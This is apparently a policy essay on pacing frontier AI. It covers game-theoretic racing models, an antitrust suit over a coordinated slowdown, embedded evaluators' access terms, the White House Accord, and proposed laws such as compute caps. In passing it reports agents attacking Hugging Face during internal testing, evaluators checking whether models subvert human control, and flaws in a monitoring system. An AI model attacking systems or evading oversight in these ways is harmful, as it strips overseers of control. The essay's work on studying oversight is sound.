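Here Λ̄(t) is the most hazard that could have accumulated by time t if both firms earn at least the profit each can guarantee itself. A firm can guarantee itself some profit by pausing, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has a reason to let safety catch up. An equilibrium with more hazard than Λ̄(t) would push profits below this guarantee.

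The ceiling on the chance of disaster offers limited reassurance. It covers every equilibrium, so wherever perpetual racing is an equilibrium, including the whole middle range, the ceiling cannot be lower than the chance of disaster in a race. It can rule out that much risk only where the danger is already high enough to make racing unstable.

### Cheating that takes time to discover

So far each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Real companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A cheater can race for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival responds. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any lag. At hazards in the middle range, it generally survives only up to a maximum lag, which is about 0.61 units of time with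 the constant hazard of 0.9 used above.

This gives embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, another purpose. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside body such as METR could shorten or remove the lag by tracking a company's internal research. For that to work, the rival has to learn the evaluators' findings quickly. A report published months later, with the most informative evidence redacted, does little to deter a sprint.

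A simpler game with invented payoffs shows how much depends on time. Two parties choose in each period whether to hold back or race:

- If both hold back, each gets 3.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If one cheats while the other holds back, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Each firm values a payoff one period from now at d times the same payoff today. If one firm cheats, the other finds out after k periods, and both race permanently from then on.

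Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint therefore holds when 3 is at least 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With d = 0.9 and k = 4, d^k is 0.656 and restraint holds. Restraint is worth 30 in total, compared with about 23.8 for cheating. It remains the better choice as long as detection takes no more than six periods.

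If there is also a 10% chance in each period that the arrangement collapses for some unrelated reason, after which both race, a party has to discount its gains from future restraint twice, once for delay and once for the chance that restraint will have ended. The discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and 0.81^4 is 0.43, so restraint fails. Each party has less to lose by cheating, even though neither has become greedier or harder to watch. For restraint to hold, each would now have to catch the other's cheating within three periods instead of six.

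### Why a known end date undoes restraint

Suppose instead that both parties know the arrangement will end after period 10. In period 10 neither has any future restraint from the other to lose, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this in period 9, and nothing they do then will change it, so they race in period 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to period 8 and each earlier period. Both therefore race from the first period, although both would have gained by keeping the arrangement.

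With the 10% chance of collapse, the arrangement also has an expected life of ten periods, but restraint can survive if detection takes three periods or fewer. Because a party never knows which period is the last, it always risks losing the benefits of future restraint if it breaks the arrangement.

In practice the unravelling is less complete, because what happens after the end date can depend on how the parties behaved before it. OpenAI and Anthropic would still deal with the same regulators, customers and recruits after a six-month pause, and a company caught cheating might suffer for it then. The argument still counts against fixed end dates, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, especially when the parties expect to have little to do with each other afterwards.

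Reasoning backwards can also help restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the risk of disaster disappears once both have stopped. At some level of technology, the extra profit from going a little further no longer justifies the extra risk if the rival goes no further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. Both can work this out in advance, so neither goes past that point.

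The difference is in the payoffs. In the ten-period game, a party gains by racing in the last period even if the other holds back, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* the last firm still going would rather stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

A single period of the invented game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would instead be a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races.

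Some critics of racing start from its supporters' beliefs that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If so, they argue, a rival that saw such a project succeeding would have reason to attack it before it was complete. The leap in capability needed to overwhelm every other military would also be the kind that makes the system hardest to control. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have decisive power over their own country. So a state that races alone may win and still end up worse off than if nobody had raced.

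Katzke and Futerman give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low because holding back together is worth 10, while racing alone is worth only 2. If cheating in the invented game gave 2.5 instead of 5, that game would also be a trust dilemma, but a party would need to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same made sense.

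A trust dilemma can therefore still end in a race. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. A government concerned only with survival would build it. Evidence that China is not racing could change its mind, so Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in verification. They doubt that any promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Verification does not change the payoffs, but it removes the reason to expect that the other side is racing.

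Whether they are right depends largely on what a lone winner would get. A leader who expects to control superintelligence, and not to be attacked on the way, will rate winning alone far above 2. If the leader also rates it above mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma returns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds more like that view, but says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

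*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, fits both views into one model. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. If they believe the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of haste, they tend to accelerate. If they believe the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

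There is some evidence that companies face a trust dilemma. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. However, an executive risks little by saying such a thing when nobody can hold him to it.

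The answer also depends on how quickly each firm can see what its rival is doing. In the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms that observe each other immediately face a trust dilemma, because pacing is better for both and neither gains by racing if the other paces. Once the lag in observation exceeds a threshold, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by racing against a rival that paces, although both would be better off pacing. Better monitoring can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, while persuading firms to trust each other achieves little if they cannot monitor each other.

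Firms that can see whether a rival has stopped may still race to disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. When trust is low, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can do harm at this moderate level, because each firm may prefer to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection helps again once it is fast enough to make that wait pointless.

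### What the models leave out

All of these results, except one part of *Racing to Ruin*, are about two players. Fudenberg and Koh note that the reasoning that leads firms to stop in time extends to more than two firms if they can all see each other stop, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so with more firms, a single one that didn't cooperate could undo the safety that all the others had gained by holding back.

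An earlier line of models deals with more competitors by treating the race as a single choice. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed. Abraham and colleagues say it shows how the teams' research ability, their hostility to each other and what they know affect the chance of disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, takes a similar approach, with firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises the total speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them succeeds. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

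Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company slowing down first. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down in response, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The pauses of 2026 hardly test this, because the companies could end them at any time.

The version of the model with a deployment lag only partly covers hidden progress. In it, every internal AI model becomes public after a fixed time and creates no risk until then. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them internally. A company can also hold an AI model back for longer, and a rival that does see it may misjudge it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong,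 so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

The fixed top speed matters as well. A cheater in the model gains ground steadily, at 1 − g per unit of time. With recursive self-improvement, a secret sprint would gain ground faster the longer it lasted, and the longest tolerable lag would probably be shorter than the formula gives. (A pause also holds capability exactly still in the model, whereas a real company might go on adding computing power for later use.)

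Two other simplifications probably make pacing look harder than it is. In the model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, and the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A real company can move researchers into safety work, as Anthropic did. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted some of the harm to others.

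Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but each player in their model is a single decision-maker with fixed aims. A government is a coalition whose members disagree and whose leaders change. One president may value restraint at 3 and cheating at 5, and a successor may value them the other way round. An agency may run a project that the negotiators know nothing about, or a legislature may refuse to pay for inspections. The invented game represents all of this as a chance that the arrangement collapses in any given period. If that chance is 10%, the arrangement has only a 66% chance of lasting four periods, even if nobody cheats.

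## An understanding between AI companies, and the antitrust case against it

On 12 September 2026 the heads of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026) gives the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though "the details need working through".

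All four agreed that the preparation stage was a good idea, but only two promised anything specific. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis only expressed approval. No company promised a particular speed, a date for slowing down or a condition for speeding up again, and Berkowitz doubted that the four meant the same thing by "slow".

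David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the talk of pacing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Both companies paused some of their work that autumn, but separately and for their own reasons.

The companies had also been in private contact. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He compared this work to airlines helping one another with safety.

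### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The complaint alleges that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs say they will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

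Their reported evidence consists of public statements. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the three replies, but that it began in July with "Pacing the Frontier". They point to the passage in which its signatories acknowledged intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down for safety on its own. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They have no problem with the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear behind Amodei's essay. He thinks AI will escape human control and could kill everyone if private agreements between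 profit-seeking companies govern its safety. Supporters of coordinated pacing fear the same outcome if each company decides alone.

The reported evidence of an agreement looks weak. Four executives praised an essay without settling any terms, and the July statement asked a government to act. Lehane's account of several weeks of talks might help the plaintiffs more, though companies can discuss safety without discussing the pace of development. To win damages, subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. That may be difficult, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, and Google released four new models by mid-November. News reports have covered the filing but apparently no ruling, so the claims remain allegations.

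### Why a pause is lawful alone and risky together

The suit rests on US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so it applies only where there is an agreement. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 raise little concern under it because each company decided to pause on its own.

Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a narrow class of agreements as illegal per se, which means companies cannot defend them by giving good reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the standard examples are price-fixing and agreements to limit output. A court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, since rival companies would be promising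 each other to hold their products back.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. An American engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would produce dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself, which is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, further class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, which federal enforcers cannot stop.

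Felstead's most awkward point is that the measures that make a pause last also help prove that an agreement exists. To trust one another, companies need firm commitments, notice of each other's test results, verification and consequences for cheating. If they put these terms in writing, they have a contract between competitors about what they will not produce.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this difficulty because they respond to what they see each other do and never need to talk. A real company could try something similar by announcing the conditions under which it would slow down, without asking anyone to promise the same. Anthropic came close to this in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. It is uncertain whether a judge would treat a series of such announcements as independent decisions or as an agreement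 made in public, and the subscribers' suit raises much the same question.

### How legal risk changes with the form of a pause

The most developed plan for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
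2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the failed model, works out why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, developers in a pause would not only stop training but also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett don't want participants to publish the weights of frontier models, because a company cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download.

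They leave open which result counts as a failure and how alike two models must be to count as "similar". These details determine whether a failed test at one company stops sales at another, so they matter to competition as much as to safety.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead explains how the antitrust risk differs between them:

| Version | What commits the developers | Antitrust risk |
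|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure; each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | Promises to one another to pause under set conditions | High, because a court could condemn it outright as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, with a pause if any developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
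| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and pauses | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The antitrust risk rises as the companies promise one another more, and largely disappears if a legislature imposes the same duties. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What US enforcers have offered

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, "or at least enable" them, by granting a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting to reassure people about its safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). His answer fits embedded evaluators, which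 each company can decide to admit on its own, but not a slowdown that companies would have to agree on together.

Current and former antitrust enforcers have been skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use them to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". According to Mondaq, which collects their remarks, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate cooperation on safety is already lawful.

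Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, was more welcoming. He also thought existing law left room for safety work, but he was considering new guidance and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On 17 September he said that none had requested a meeting, according to Perfil. But by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

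Companies could seek legal cover in several ways:

- **A business review letter.** Companies describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it intends to challenge it. This suits a well-defined project, such as joint testing.
- **General guidance.** In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC explained how companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk. Similar guidance could cover dangerous flaws in AI models. The 2014 statement deliberately stayed away from competitors' output and strategic plans, however, so it offers little help with an agreement about training runs or release dates.
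- **A statutory exemption.** This would give companies the most certainty, but only Congress can create one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing safe harbours such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research.
- **Talks that the government convenes.** Officials in the room could keep the companies from straying into prices or customers. But without a waiver that has legal force, a limit on output that competitors agree there is still an agreement between competitors.

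Letters and guidance tell companies how federal enforcers will use their discretion. A court may find them persuasive, but they do not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Neither a letter nor guidance would have prevented the subscribers from suing, and Mondaq expects that private litigants may keep trying to punish AI companies for safety measures that regulators accept.

There isn't much general guidance either. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department and the FTC began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July.

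Kanter's argument works for sharing test methods or reporting a flaw, but it doesn't resolve the worry about a careless rival. The enforcers' suspicion is also reasonable. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Large companies could choose a standard they already meet and a newcomer cannot afford to meet. Felstead wants a legal route for safety pauses but opposes a general exemption for the same reason, and would attach conditions to keep that route from covering ordinary collusion.

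### How far the evaluators can see

Even a lawful agreement would achieve little if the companies could not verify each other's compliance. Their main response so far has been to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have done on quite different terms.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture was a poor choice by the standard a group of evaluators had set out in an open letter, that nobody should evaluate a lab with which they have other significant business.

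METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic admitted in October, has much broader access. It is the only outside assessor in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

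OpenAI began more cautiously, with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive material. The evaluators could not reveal what it had removed.

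On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a larger programme. The most detailed published terms are those of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out many of them. They compare with METR's terms at Anthropic as follows:

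| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six researchers for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and handling of risk | Whether models try to subvert human control, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names |
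| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic has no right to block | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof for anything employees tell it |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

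Both evaluators can tell readers how redactions limit what they can show, but a reader of Apollo's report may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

The other three assessments at OpenAI are also narrow. METR proposed a much broader survey, but will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run, where it can choose what to investigate. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff. In thezvi's view, none of the four has the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

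Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said these conversations matter because employees can tell an evaluator what it is missing. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he had asked colleagues why evaluators were haggling over access that Altman had already promised in public, and nobody had a good answer. As a former employee in dispute with the company, Balesni is not a neutral witness, but Apollo's terms support his complaint.

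OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The companies also have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. thezvi suspects that full access is expensive and annoying even for a company with no misconduct to hide, because it still has intellectual property to protect.

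Anthropic's arrangement is better, but METR's six people cannot watch everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

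Most of this work concerns whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would detect it. To support an agreement on pace, evaluators would also have to find out how fast a company's models were improving and whether the company had really stopped the work it claimed to have stopped. METR has estimated the pace of improvement at Anthropic. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and these figures could help outsiders follow the company's progress.

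METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle become the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an intermediary could also ease some of the antitrust concerns. METR would need the right to warn one company about the other, whereas the terms the companies have announced are mostly about what it may tell the public. METR would also have to disclose very little. A notice that a company had or had not kept its commitment would reveal far less to a competitor than a training schedule would.

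### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Earlier that month, President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He described the accord as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

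The accord included Meta and Nvidia as well as the four companies whose chief executives endorsed pacing on 12 September. Nvidia supplies the chips on which much of the industry depends. All six companies have now publicly accepted outside assessment, and the US government has shown that it can bring them together.

None of the three reported elements limits how fast a company may develop AI. This makes the accord much safer under antitrust law than a joint pause would be, but it also gives signatories no reason to expect their rivals to slow down. Tom's Guide points out that the companies also keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

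A weak shared promise can even displace a stronger one made by a single company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord. According to thezvi, the company did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access, made 17 days before the accord. The new assessment programme may well satisfy the accord, but it falls short of Altman's promise.

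### Starting before everyone agrees

An arrangement among American companies also leaves out China. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei's proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

There is still a case for starting with a few willing parties. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that an imperfect mechanism soon is better than a perfect one later, particularly when institutions have to learn by using it. He is writing about how companies and governments would respond together to an AI disaster. He thinks developers' safety policies focus on preventing one and include too little about what happens if prevention fails.

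Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis plans. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. Filers might put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. He argues that even a few filings would help, because each participant would have a better idea of what the others would do. He cites the International Health Regulations, under which countries must report dangerous outbreaks. Those countries' practical capacity still lags behind what they have formally agreed to, which he takes as a reason to start building capacity early.

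This argument also applies well to preparing for pacing. Evaluators can learn their job at two companies before a third lets them in, and common formats for reporting incidents don't require every developer's consent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that race too far past the safe level no longer gain by stopping, which is another reason to hurry.

It applies less well to the slowdown itself. Two companies' crisis plans are still useful if a third company refuses to file one, but if two companies slow down and a third does not, the third may take the lead and bring about the danger anyway. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to contribute jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, as AI companies do not know where theirs lies, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

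A registry might still help with pacing if companies filed with a public authority the conditions under which they would pause. Each company could then learn when its rivals meant to pause without promising them anything or dealing with them directly. A court could still ask whether the filings amounted to an agreement, so the companies would want the authority's legal powers settled before they filed.

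## Proposals to set the pace by US law

A federal law would bind every frontier developer in the United States, including any that would rather race than join a voluntary arrangement, and a new chief executive could not withdraw the company from it. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

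A law could also stop a company from removing evaluators it no longer wants there. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. A reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of access, so a bank can't shut them out when their findings become damaging.

It is much less clear what such a law should limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Opponents therefore attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters claim benefits that pacing may not bring. Four proposals from the second half of 2026 are specific enough to compare.

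### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay Amodei offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", built on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses a new frontier model's alignment, its own monitoring and its security each time it starts training the model or using it internally. It discloses serious incidents to the public.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
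3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. An agency such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the thresholds. Amodei gives no values.

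The law would cover only frontier developers. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness.

Risk assessments, tests and evaluators would slow a company only if they found something bad enough for the government to block. thezvi supports them but doubts that any requirement for risk reports could keep a determined company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's AI safety law, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will, if necessary, write one document to satisfy the law and use another in practice.

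When the head of a leading AI company outlines rules for his own industry, critics quickly allege regulatory capture. Sacks had already done so in September. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside auditors would come from a small circle of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers the question by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually seek and obtain the regulation that governs them.

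Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the companies' safety worries are genuine. But he told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that the companies are also commercially vulnerable. A September report by Mozilla put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

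Some of Amodei's principles would do little to protect established companies from competition. A waiting period that applies only at the frontier would slow the leading companies but wouldn't affect a smaller competitor until it caught up. Established companies could more easily turn licensed testers and safety thresholds to their advantage.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the charge than the text of the principles is. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the essay's proposals, said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That bill, an industry draft from October, would override certain state AI laws and stop the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make passing his five principles a top priority.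 Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would achieve

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would give people time to study each new model before using it to help build the next.

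Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures assume a law that takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

A company would keep working with its older models during each wait, so it would lose only the extra help the newest one could have given. That help is worth more once AI does most of the research, which is probably why the later milestone moves further.

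Lifland's assumptions are generous. Congress is unlikely to pass anything by January, and Amodei's wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was significant. It could also label ordinary research as safety work. Either tactic would make the delay shorter than Lifland estimates, unless the agency used its power to extend the wait.

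Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

### The AI Futures Project's options and the compute cap

A week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for a US law:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models. The law could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
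- **Minimum compute shares.** Companies spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **Older models only.** Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the law sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

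The group would start with the simplest measure and move toward more effective ones that are harder to run, choosing between the compute shares and the rule on older models. It is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree on whether to begin sooner.

The publication rule is meant to solve an enforcement problem. Much AI research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator could not easily separate the two. A company that has to publish what it does with its safety compute gains little by using it for capabilities research, because it pays the full cost and its competitors share the results. But companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

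In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) later turned the idea of compute shares into an AI R&D compute cap, which limits the share of its compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Any job that improves capabilities at all would count toward the cap, even if it also serves safety. In their example, pacing reduces capabilities R&D from 64% of a company's compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

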